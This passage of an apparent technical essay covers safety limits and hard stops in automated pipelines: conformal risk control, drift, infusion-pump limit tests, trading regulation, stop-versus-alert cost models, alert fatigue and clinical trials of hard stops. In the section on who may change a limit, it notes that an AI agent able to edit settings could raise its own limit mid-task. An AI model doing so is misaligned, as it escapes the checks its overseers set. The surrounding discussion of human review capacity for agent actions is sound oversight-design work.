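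The loss can also be an amount of money, in which case the guarantee needs a hard stop to cap the largest loss. Suppose the retailer wants to lose no more than an average of $50 per order on surplus stock. With the bound of 3,000 cases, no snack order is worth more than $30,000, so the largest loss is a quarter of that, or $7,500. Losses on 999 calibration orders may then total up to $42,500. Without the bound, the retailer could lose $100,000 on an order for 40,000 cases. B/(n+1) would be $100, twice the target, and no threshold would qualify.

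It also needs a loss that never rises as the gate gets stricter. Missed errors meet this condition, but the combined loss from missed errors and false stops does not, because a stricter gate makes more false stops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss fails this condition, its expected value can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They fix this by replacing each case's loss with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one.

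This repair is nearly useless for a gate. The strictest gate blocks every correct output, so each correct output would count as a false stop even at thresholds that release it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases the guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one case hardly changes the chosen threshold. It would be simpler for the retailer to use the original method for missed errors and count false stops separately.

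### What drift does to the guarantee

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Cases drawn independently from an unchanging source satisfy this assumption, but a year of emails may not, because shops change how they write orders and the retailer may replace the language model. Exchangeability also fails if someone who knows the threshold writes emails to get past it.

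*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) calculates how far the guarantee can loosen. It measures drift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. If cases are independent and losses lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee loosens by at most twice the average distance between the distributions of the old cases and that of the new one.

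Suppose each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the distance. The oldest of the 999 emails is then about 0.1 away from the new one, and the average distance is 0.05. The guarantee loosens from 1 percent to about 11 percent, even though neighbouring emails are almost indistinguishable.

Giving recent emails more weight reduces the addition. Farinhas and colleagues use weights that shrink by 1 percent with each step back in time, which in this example cuts it from about ten points to about two. But the 999 emails then count for only about 99, so the term for the unseen email rises to about 1 percent, which uses up the whole target. The retailer would have to accept a higher target or let the weights shrink more slowly.

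The bound is a worst case, so the actual error rate may be much lower. But the retailer usually doesn't know the distance, so it can't tell how much of the guarantee remains. If it replaces the language model, all its calibration cases come from the old model, and giving recent ones more weight won't help. It needs to run the new model on a fresh set of checked emails before trusting the threshold again.

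### Testing limits against known mistakes

The third approach is to make the mistakes on purpose and see which ones a proposed limit catches. Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues did this for infusion pumps in the neonatal intensive care unit of Helsinki University Hospital (*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, 2022). A nurse sets the pump's rate, and the pump's software compares it with a limit for that drug.

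The researchers began with the unit's 601 medication error reports from 2018 and 2019. Of these, 21 involved a wrong infusion rate, and 11 of those gave enough detail to show what had gone wrong. Six were decimal errors, five of which led to ten times the intended rate. In two others, someone had mixed up the rates of two infusions. The researchers turned these mistakes into test cases and added twofold and fivefold errors to represent smaller slips.

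The researchers set each upper limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves room for rounding. For fentanyl, a strong painkiller, the highest usual dose was 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, so the limit was 2.2. All the limits were soft, because doctors in intensive care sometimes need to exceed the usual maximum. They then programmed the pumps for two imaginary babies weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms.

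| Programmed rate | Test cases | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| Tenfold error | 32 | 32 |
| Fivefold error | 32 | 26 |
| Twofold error | 32 | 12 |
| Another drug's rate | 98 | 24 |

The limits caught every tenfold error and caused no false alerts, but they missed wrong doses below the usual maximum. Dopamine, which raises blood pressure, had a limit of 16.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A baby who should get 2 but gets 10 receives five times the intended dose without an alert. At that starting dose, only an error of more than eightfold triggers one. The limits missed most mix-ups between drugs for the same reason.

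The researchers chose how many cases of each kind to include, so the total of 94 alerts in 194 faulty cases does not estimate how many errors the pumps would catch on the ward. Nurses often override alerts from soft limits, and an overridden alert does not prevent the error. All the limits were upper limits, so they could not have caught the one reported decimal error that led to a tenth of the intended rate.

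Any pipeline that uses a fixed maximum would miss errors in the same way. A maximum catches an error only if the wrong value exceeds it, so a large error can go undetected when the intended value is small. Kuitunen and colleagues suggest linking the pump to the patient's electronic record so that the prescribed rate goes directly to the pump. A retailer can similarly compare each order with the forecast it was based on, although this won't help if the forecast is wrong.

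The retailer can run its own version of the test on the range check for the snack, using correct orders as well as mistakes.

| Test case | Order | Bound of 1,500 | Bound of 3,000 | Bound of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ordinary week | 1,000 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correct, holiday week | 3,500 | **False stop** | **False stop** | Passes |
| Packets counted as cases | 40,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
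| Fivefold error, ordinary week | 5,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Fivefold error, quiet week | 2,000 | Stopped | **Missed** | **Missed** |
| Another product's quantity | 2,500 | Stopped | **Missed** | **Missed** |

A bound of 4,000 does better on this test than 3,000 because it catches the same errors and lets the holiday order through. But the test contains no errors between 3,000 and 4,000, which only the lower bound would catch. The test covers only mistakes that somebody has recorded or imagined, so the retailer should add each new mistake it discovers.

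Such a test is harder to write for an agent that produces free text, because a contract summary has no number comparable to a drug's usual maximum dose. Developers can still test the parts that have ranges, such as amounts, dates, recipients and the number of tool calls.

### Who may change a limit

The retailer might keep the bound at 3,000 and raise it only for the holiday week. The buyer would naturally be the one to request this, but also has the most to gain from loosening a limit that gets in the way.

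In securities trading, the EU's markets supervisor ESMA recommends in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the trading, risk management and compliance departments set limits together, with help from IT. Traders know what the business needs, risk managers know how much the firm can lose, and compliance staff know the law. A trader should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. Traders also should not be able to avoid the block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

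ESMA gives traders more freedom to continue past soft blocks, which should trip at lower thresholds. It recommends requiring traders to take an active step first, such as re-entering the order details. Repeated soft blocks should alert the staff who monitor trading.

For the retailer, this means a buyer can request a higher limit, but someone outside purchasing has to approve it. Anyone on duty can safely be allowed to tighten a limit, since the worst result is usually a false stop. The ordering and purchasing programs should not have permission to edit the limits. This matters most for AI agents that can write files or change settings, because an agent could otherwise raise its own limit while completing a task.

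A temporary increase in a bound needs an expiry date that the gate enforces. Suppose the retailer raises the bound to 4,000 on 20 December and nobody remembers to lower it. In February, a fault turns an order for 1,000 cases into 3,800, and the range check passes it. If the gate stores the higher bound with an end date of 2 January, the old bound returns automatically. Loosened and oversized limits at Citigroup contributed to a sudden fall in European share prices in 2022.

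A series of small permanent changes can do the same harm. If the retailer raises its 3,000-case bound by 10 percent every month, the bound grows to more than 9,400 cases within a year, though no single change looks large. ESMA warns that minor recalibrations of a trading algorithm can build up into a material change that nobody has tested. One defence is to compare each proposed limit with the limit at the last full review instead of with last month's.

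Setting every product's bound at three times its ordinary demand would allow a total of $3.6 million in unpaid orders, so the retailer still needs the $2 million exposure limit. Keeping that limit fixed also makes temporary increases safer. When the retailer raises the snack's bound for the holiday, the limit still caps the loss if something goes wrong that week.

### Where the law requires stops

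Rule 15c3-5, the American rule on brokers' order limits, took effect in 2011. It also covers alternative trading systems and brokers that give customers direct access to a market, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010). It does not set amounts for the credit and capital thresholds, so each broker chooses its own.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, which prevents a customer from raising its own limit. Some regulatory checks are a narrow exception. The National Law Review reports the SEC staff's view that a broker may assign these by contract to a customer that is itself a broker-dealer, if the customer is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. Brokers may also use risk-management software from independent companies.

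A threshold satisfies the SEC's market access rule only if it can block an order. In its first case under the rule, the SEC charged that Knight Capital had a position limit on one account but had not automatically linked that limit to order entry, according to WilmerHale. The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls comply.

The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to block orders outside set price ranges and orders of unusually large value or volume, and to limit the number of messages they send. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it. These rules have applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, a copy of the relevant article.

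The regulation also requires a throttle on repeated execution. After an algorithm has applied its strategy a set number of times, the trading system must shut off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Alerts must reach monitoring staff within five seconds of an event, but they can't replace the automatic blocks.

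A firm may override a block on an order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management department must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. Like the American rule, the regulation lets the firm choose the numbers, though it lists factors for setting risk limits, such as the firm's capital, strategy and experience with algorithmic trading. It also requires limits on exposure, where appropriate, for individual clients, traders and trading desks and for the firm as a whole.

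Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or a similar procedure. It sets no threshold at which the system must stop by itself, so a company could comply and still have no hard stop between its stages. A person may well have time to press the button on a system that sorts job applications, but would have had eight minutes to do so in the retailer's runaway-order fault.

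AI-based trading does not currently count as high-risk under the Act, as ESMA notes, although the EU reviews the list of high-risk uses every year. Trading algorithms therefore fall outside Article 14, but the 2017 regulation still requires them to have automatic blocks. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

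## When stopping costs less than alerting: a decision model

After setting a limit, the retailer has to decide what the gate should do with an order that exceeds it. The gate can block the order, release it and alert the buyer, or release it and log it. A small cost model can compare these options. The model is only an illustration with invented figures, though parts of it resemble published models from medicine and weather forecasting.

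### The cost of each response

Suppose the gate flags a large order for Christmas trees. If the order is wrong and goes through, the retailer will have thousands of trees in January that it can't sell.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a flagged order is wrong | 5 percent |
| L | Loss if a wrong order goes through | $500,000 |
| C | Cost of a false stop, here the sales lost while a correct order waits | $8,000 |
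| h | Chance that the buyer acts on an alert | 0.21 |
| d | Share of the loss already suffered by then | 0.3 |

The expected cost of each response to a flagged order is:

```
log:        pL
alert:      pL × [1 − h(1 − d)]
hard stop:  (1 − p) × C
```

A log prevents nothing, so its expected cost is 5 percent of $500,000, or $25,000. An alert helps only if the buyer acts on it, which has a probability of 0.21, and by then the grower has cut 30 percent of the surplus trees. The alert therefore prevents 0.21 × 0.7, or about 15 percent, of the expected loss, leaving an expected cost of about $21,300. A hard stop prevents the whole loss from a wrong order but costs $8,000 when the order is correct, which is 95 percent of the time, so its expected cost is $7,600.

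The result reverses if the buyer acts on nine alerts in ten (h = 0.9) and reaches the grower when only 5 percent of the trees are down (d = 0.05). The alert then costs about $3,600, half as much as the stop.

The model leaves out wrong orders that stay within the limit, because they cost the same whichever response the retailer chooses. It also ignores the buyer's time and assumes that an alert never leads the buyer to cancel a correct order.

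### The break-even point

A stop and an alert cost the same when

```
p = C / (C + L × [1 − h(1 − d)])
```

Above that value of p, the stop is cheaper.

| Alternative to a stop | Cost at p = 5 percent | A stop is cheaper if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Log | $25,000 | 1.6 percent |
| Alert to the slow buyer | $21,325 | 1.8 percent |
| Alert to the prompt buyer | $3,625 | 9.9 percent |

The formula for a log, C/(C + L), has the same form as a theoretical rule for when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), the rule is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting L for B and C for H gives the retailer's formula.

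A threshold also implies how much worse one error is than the other. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats at a 5 percent risk of disease, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating unnecessarily. A retailer that stops a tree order, rather than just logging it, once the risk that it is wrong reaches 1.6 percent is treating a wrong order as about 62 times worse than a false stop. If its managers find that ratio absurd, they have chosen the wrong threshold or the wrong costs.

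At p = 2 percent, 49 of every 50 stops would be false, yet stopping would still cost less than alerting the slow buyer. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) makes the same argument about the body's defences, such as pain and vomiting. When a response does little harm and a missed danger could be catastrophic, an optimal system gives many false alarms. A high share of false stops therefore does not by itself show that a limit is badly set.

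If nobody reads the alert, or the whole loss occurs before anyone can act, h is zero and the alert costs $25,000, the same as a log. Paté-Cornell (2004) writes in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that warning signals help an organisation only if it has channels to communicate them and ways to react. One of her examples is the Firestone tyres that blew out on Ford Explorers. The insurer State Farm detected the first signals in 1998, but Ford reacted only after 500 injuries and roughly 150 deaths. Ford's warranty covered the car and Firestone's covered the tyres, which split the information between the two companies.

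### When a stop or an alert is the better choice

Changing one value at a time shows what matters. The cheapest response in each row is in bold.

| Change | Stop | Alert, slow buyer | Alert, prompt buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | $7,600 | $21,325 | **$3,625** |
| Fast loss (d = 0.9) | **$7,600** | $24,475 | $22,750 |
| Cheap fallback (C = $1,000) | **$950** | $21,325 | $3,625 |
| Flag usually right (p = 50 percent) | **$4,000** | $213,250 | $36,250 |
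| Ambiguous flag (p = 1 percent) | $7,920 | $4,265 | **$725** |
| Costly delay (C = $50,000) | $47,500 | $21,325 | **$3,625** |
| Reversible order (L = $20,000) | $7,600 | $853 | **$145** |

With the original values of p, L and C, alerting costs less than stopping only if h(1 − d) is above about 0.7. If more than about 30 percent of the loss happens before anyone can respond, stopping is cheaper even if the buyer acts on every alert, so hiring better reviewers cannot replace a stop.

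A soft stop holds the order until the buyer answers, so d falls to zero because a late reply no longer lets the order through. It may leave h unchanged, because holding the order does little to make an inattentive buyer more careful. With the slow buyer, the expected loss is still $19,750, plus the cost of the delay.

When delay is expensive, a hard stop can be worse than doing nothing. In a week when holding a tree order costs $50,000 in lost sales, stopping costs $47,500 per flag, while only logging the flag costs $25,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay does more harm than the action it blocks.

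Guides for developers of AI agents often sort actions in a similar way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends allowing safe, reversible actions, notifying the user of recoverable ones, and blocking irreversible or high-stakes ones, such as deleting data or sending money, until the user approves. In the terms used here, that block is a soft stop, because the user can let the action continue. The guide classes sending an email as recoverable, which is doubtful, since the recipient may read it before the sender can do anything. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) considers the size of the possible damage as well as reversibility. It also includes hard stops, in the form of rules that deny some actions unconditionally.

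Neither guide accounts for the probability p that the flagged action is wrong, although p affects the answer as much as the other values do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests sending a case to a person, with a statement of the missing evidence, when the gate cannot determine whether the action is wrong. In the paper's experiment, a gate that handled only the cases it could decide reduced completed unsafe effects by roughly 40 percentage points without human help.

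The retailer shouldn't use one average p and one average L if the two rise together. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the medical formula assumes the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent. Suppose half the flagged tree orders are slightly over the limit, with a 1 percent chance of being wrong and a loss of $10,000 if they are. The other half are enormous, with a 9 percent chance of being wrong and a loss of $990,000. The averages are still 5 percent and $500,000, but the expected loss from logging is $44,600 per flag instead of $25,000. The retailer should log the small excesses, which cost an average of $100 each to log and $7,920 to stop, and stop the enormous ones, which cost $89,100 to log and $7,280 to stop.

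### Attention runs out

The model treats h as fixed, but the number of alerts can change it. As with the control chart, most flags are false when errors are rare, even if the gate is accurate. If one output in 2,000 is wrong and the gate catches every error but also flags 1 percent of correct outputs, p is about 5 percent.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same difficulty in cars, where collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of warnings will be genuine. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still names this problem as a primary cause of fatigue among computer security analysts, two decades after Axelsson set out the statistics.

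*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models how false alarms make people respond less. In its version of the fable, answering a cry takes six villagers an hour at $10 each, and a wolf kills three sheep worth $200 each. The response costs $60 and prevents a loss of $600, so the boy should call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his calls could then be false, but the villagers stop responding long before that.

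Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, q, the chance that people act on a warning. A warning then costs qC + (1 − q)pL, where C is the cost of responding whether or not the wolf comes. If q stays constant, the best warning threshold is still C/L. But if q rises with the threshold, because a higher threshold means fewer false alarms, the boy should warn only when he is more certain. In their simplest case, q equals the threshold, all forecast probabilities are equally common and C/L is close to zero. The best threshold is then about 58 percent, far above C/L.

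That is a large change, but it depends on an assumed curve relating thresholds to compliance, and Roulston and Smith call the real relationship "poorly understood". In their model, raising the threshold cuts costs by less than 5 percent when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms.

Waiting for more certainty also delays the alert. *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) models the trade-off between false alerts and lead time when people remember earlier alerts. For the retailer, an earlier alert lowers d because fewer trees are down, but h also falls if early alerts are more often wrong.

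In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to AI agents. The paper simulates the review of 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan labelled as needing approval or blocking. A program scores each action and either allows it or holds it for a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed capacity. Beyond that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a floor of 20 percent.

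| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions held at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the program holds everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| 25 | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

Holding every action was less safe than holding about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about real people. The high failure rates also reflect a deliberately difficult set of actions.

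To apply Turan's curve to the tree example, suppose the prompt buyer has a capacity of 25 alerts per shift and d stays at 0.05. The 38th alert of the shift then has an expected cost of $7,425, compared with $7,600 for a stop, and the 39th has an expected cost of $7,900. The retailer should therefore send at most 38 alerts a shift and stop any further flagged orders. If the capacity is two, in line with Treynor Sloss's figure for on-call staff, the retailer should switch to stops after the 15th alert.

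The floor matters more than the exact point of the change. At Turan's floor of 20 percent, an alert to an overloaded buyer costs $20,250. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler curve, in which a person improves during a short warm-up and then tires. Accuracy falls towards 70, 60 or 50 percent in its three example curves. With a floor of 70 percent for h, an alert to a tired buyer costs $8,375, only $775 more than a stop.

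Zhang and colleagues also trained a program to divide image-classification tasks between a model and a person according to the person's workload so far. The program was more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance. But their human experts were simulated as well, so the result shows that allowing for fatigue helps if people tire roughly as the simulation assumes.

Too many alerts can also raise d. If 12 alerts arrive each hour and the buyer can handle 10, 16 are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. A new alert then waits more than an hour and a half while the grower keeps cutting trees.

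Not all the evidence supports the "cry wolf" assumption. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note on public warnings, writes that people usually respond just as readily after a single false alarm if they understand why it happened. The same isn't true of repeated false alarms, but explanations can make people more willing to accept those too. An alert that names the exceeded limit and the likely cause may therefore keep h higher than a bare warning would.

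Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots who performed a steering task while watching for aircraft on a collision course. The alerting system was right 75 percent of the time in both experiments. In one experiment, its errors were evenly split between false alarms and misses, and in the other, false alarms outnumbered misses by four to one. The pilots complied less with the system that gave more false alarms, yet their accuracy and steering improved. More than half of the aircraft in the main alert conditions were on a collision course, so the result may not apply to a pipeline where one output in 2,000 is wrong.

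The retailer should therefore choose the limit and the response together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, treat an automated alarm and its human operator as one detection system. They find that the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms for the alarm alone is not the best one for the combined system, and that designers should take the operator's workload into account. In their model, the operator and the alarm also observe partly correlated signals. A buyer who checks a suspicious forecast against the same faulty data table that produced it is likely to approve the order, even when rested and attentive.

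Reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense to choose carefully which orders they see. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that, at a 1 percent false-positive rate, sending selected cases to human reviewers improved detection by about 15 percent over having them review everything, but warns that the gain may not hold at other rates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person. Above that limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

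### When the stop itself does harm

In the model, a false stop costs the retailer money, but stopping a wrong order costs nothing. In practice, the shops still need trees after the gate blocks a wrong order. If the fallback is to order nothing, the delay costs $8,000 whether or not the order was wrong, which raises the average cost of stopping from $7,600 to $8,000 per flag. The difference is small when most stops are false.

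The length of the stop makes a larger difference. Suppose the $8,000 is the cost of one day's delay. If the gate blocks an order at the start of a three-day weekend and nobody can release it, a false stop costs $24,000. The average cost per flag then rises to $22,800, more than the $21,325 for alerting the slow buyer. A hard stop contains the loss even if nobody reads an alert, but someone still has to clear it, and that may be the same overworked buyer. A fallback that sends a modest order in the meantime reduces the dependence on that person.

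Stopping an order can also harm people outside the retailer. A blocked tree order may leave a haulage firm with empty trucks, a cost that does not appear in the retailer's accounts. If the order were for insulin, a delay could injure patients, and C might be larger than L. The retailer should then let the order through with an alert or find a fallback that supplies the patients while someone checks the order.

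### Pipelines that trip together

Suppose 20 retailers buy forecasts from the same service and use the same limit. If an unusually cold December pushes real demand for trees above that limit, all 20 gates block correct orders in the same week.

If each false stop still costs $8,000, the total is $160,000, the same as for 20 false stops spread over several years. The timing changes the average cost only when one stop makes another more expensive. That happens here because all the retailers reorder a few days later and the growers cannot fill every order. If the shortage raises the cost of each false stop to $30,000, stopping costs $28,500 per flag and alerting the slow buyer becomes cheaper. A retailer that estimated C from years when it alone had a false stop would not anticipate this increase.

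Retailers can reduce the risk by using different fallbacks, releasing the most urgent orders first, or temporarily raising the limit for a known busy season.

### Less checking because a stop exists

A buyer who trusts the gate may stop looking at orders that pass it. Wickens and Colcombe distinguish compliance (how people respond when an alarm sounds) from reliance (how far they trust it when it is silent). People who expect the alarm to catch every problem can give more attention to other work, which is useful unless the alarm misses something.

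Suppose that, for the tree orders, the hard stop leads the buyer to check less, so that spot checks catch only 10 percent of the wrong orders that pass the gate, down from 30 percent. Each missed error then costs an extra $100,000 on average, a fifth of $500,000. The stop saves about $13,700 per flag compared with alerting the slow buyer. To cancel that saving, the gate would have to miss about one wrong order for every seven flags, or nearly three for every one it catches. Reduced checking is therefore a more serious objection to a stop with a loose limit than to one that catches most errors.

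An alert may also weaken checking, because the buyer can take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong. The comparison depends on how much more people trust a stop than an alert. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly to keep them engaged and preserve their skills. The retailer could ask the buyer to set a few order quantities each week without seeing the forecast.

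### Measuring p, h and d

The model can compare the responses only after someone has measured its inputs. Accounts and contracts may give reasonable estimates of L and C, but p, h and d depend on the particular gate and the people who respond to it.

To measure p, the retailer has to find out whether each flagged order was correct, including the orders it blocked. If five of 100 flagged orders are wrong, the 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 1.6 to 11.3 percent. That range includes the break-even points for both the slow buyer and the prompt one, so 100 cases are too few to choose between stopping and alerting for either buyer.

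To estimate h, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests inserting known errors into the stream of approvals and counting how many the reviewers catch. The retailer could send the buyer alerts about invented orders, with the supplier's system disconnected. But frequent tests make errors more common, which may keep the buyer more alert than usual and make the estimate of h too high. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* acknowledges a similar problem with its experiment. Half of the proposed actions were malicious, and professional reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently. Clinical trials and hospital records include responses measured during daily work, though from clinicians rather than people supervising AI pipelines.

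Measuring d requires the time of each alert, the time somebody acted and a record of how the loss grew in between. For the trees, this means asking the grower how many had been felled by each hour. An average response time is not enough if the loss comes in jumps. If the grower cuts nothing for four hours and then fells the whole order in the fifth, a buyer who responds after three hours prevents the entire loss, but one who responds after five prevents none of it.

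## Clinical trials of hard stops against warnings

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers have measured how people respond to blocks and warnings during ordinary work. When doctors enter drug orders into a computer, software can check each order before it goes to the pharmacy, much as a gate checks a purchase order before it goes to the supplier. Researchers can randomly assign some doctors to a hard stop and others in the same hospital to a weaker response. Season, staffing and patient mix then affect both groups alike, so a large difference in their orders is probably due to the check.

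### A nearly hard stop on two drugs

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began such a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients who take warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered both drugs, but 166 inpatients still received the combination in the 2003–2004 financial year, according to *Optimizing Use of Drugs*, a set of slides from the university's centre for clinical epidemiology (CCEB).

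The researchers randomly assigned half of 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to the new stop. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, when a clinician ordered both drugs at once or ordered one for a patient already taking the other, a pop-up window appeared with a message that the system could not process the order. The clinician could get past it by phoning a pharmacist or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. The phone call fits the definition of a hard stop because a third party has to release the order. The other exception is closer to a soft stop because clinicians could use it on their own, so the researchers called the alert "nearly" hard.

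The trial compared a block by a computer with the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist recommended ending the joint order. The control is described this way in the trial's registration, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, and by Penn Medicine, the university's hospital group. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US government site about patient safety, instead calls the control a "less stringent warning", which suggests a milder pop-up.

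The researchers counted a response as the desired one if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) with the hard stop and in 20 of 148 cases (13.5 percent) in the control group. The odds of reordering were therefore 0.75 with the stop and 6.4 in the control group, which gives an odds ratio of 0.12. The adjusted odds ratio was also 0.12, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.045 to 0.33. Even the upper end of that interval would mean that the stop cut the odds of reordering by two-thirds.

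The ten-minute window may favour the stop, because if a pharmacist phoned after 20 minutes and persuaded the doctor to change the order, the change presumably did not count. Abandoning an order also counted as a success whether or not the order was wrong, and some patients need both drugs.

Clinicians rarely met this stop. The group assigned to it had about 990 members and received 194 alerts in six months, roughly one for every five clinicians. The trial therefore could not test whether doctors who met a dozen such stops a day might learn to enter the pneumonia exception out of habit. Even with so few alerts, clinicians reordered after 83 of them, 78 times for warfarin and five times for the antibiotic.

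### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it expected the stop to work and thought it wrong to leave the control group with the usual phone calls. As a compromise, the researchers set up a monitoring board to review every case that triggered an alert. According to the CCEB slides, that board ended the trial early, in February 2007, because it feared harm to patients in the group with the stop. Two patients who needed the antibiotic immediately had received it late, and two others had waited for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reported delays of up to three days, though Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm.

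Strom thought the clinicians had probably become distracted before they phoned the pharmacist. If so, the stop worked as designed, and the weak point was the next step, which relied on a busy person remembering to call. The researchers had also expected a substitute to be available because, according to the slides, an infection rarely responds to only one antibiotic. But David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston pointed out in an editorial published with the trial that this antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that for these patients the delay was more dangerous than the combination.

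At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, so the stop produced about 85 more, with one delayed treatment for every 21 reorders prevented. On these rough figures, the stop did more good than harm only if a delay was, on average, less than 21 times as bad as one of the joint orders it prevented. Four delays are too few for a precise ratio. If each came from a separate alert, the 95 percent confidence interval for the delay rate runs from about 0.6 to 5.2 percent of alerts.

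The monitoring board found the delays by following up each alert. Without its reviews, the trial would have appeared to show a fourfold improvement with no drawbacks. After the trial ended, the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with certain HIV patients.

Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly. His example of a justified one is a stop that blocks an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, for a pregnant woman. In the cost model's terms, the order is almost certainly wrong (high p), the loss could be severe (high L), and delaying acne treatment does little harm (low C). The warfarin stop had a much higher C for a few patients, and the software could not identify them.

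### Interrupting without blocking

The same group also tested an alert that required a response but still allowed the order. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) assigned 1,963 clinicians to this alert or to a passive one that came with the commercial ordering system. Both warned against combining warfarin with NSAIDs, a class of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2009), the new alert asked for a "reason for override", so it was a soft stop. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007.

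| | Antibiotic trial | NSAID trial |
|---|---|---|
| New alert | Nearly hard stop | Soft stop that asks for a reason |
| Control | Phone call from a pharmacist | Passive message on the screen |
| Desired response, new alert | 57.2 percent (111 of 194) | 25 percent (114 of 464) |
| Desired response, control | 13.5 percent (20 of 148) | 28 percent (154 of 560) |
| Adjusted odds ratio for an unwanted order | 0.12 (0.045 to 0.33) | 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) |

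Asking for a reason had no measurable benefit. The confidence interval includes both a modest benefit and a doubling of the odds of an unwanted order, but it rules out a benefit close to that of the nearly hard stop. This suggests that blocking changed clinicians' behaviour in the antibiotic trial and that the interruption alone would have had little effect.

Comparing the two trials gives weaker evidence than comparing the groups within either one, because neither trial randomised clinicians between a hard stop and a soft one for the same drugs. The trials also had different controls, and clinicians may have had better reasons for some drug combinations than for others. The low response to the NSAID alerts doesn't measure h, the chance that someone acts on an alert about a wrong order, because some of the orders that clinicians kept may have been right.

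### Reviews of hard stops and alerts

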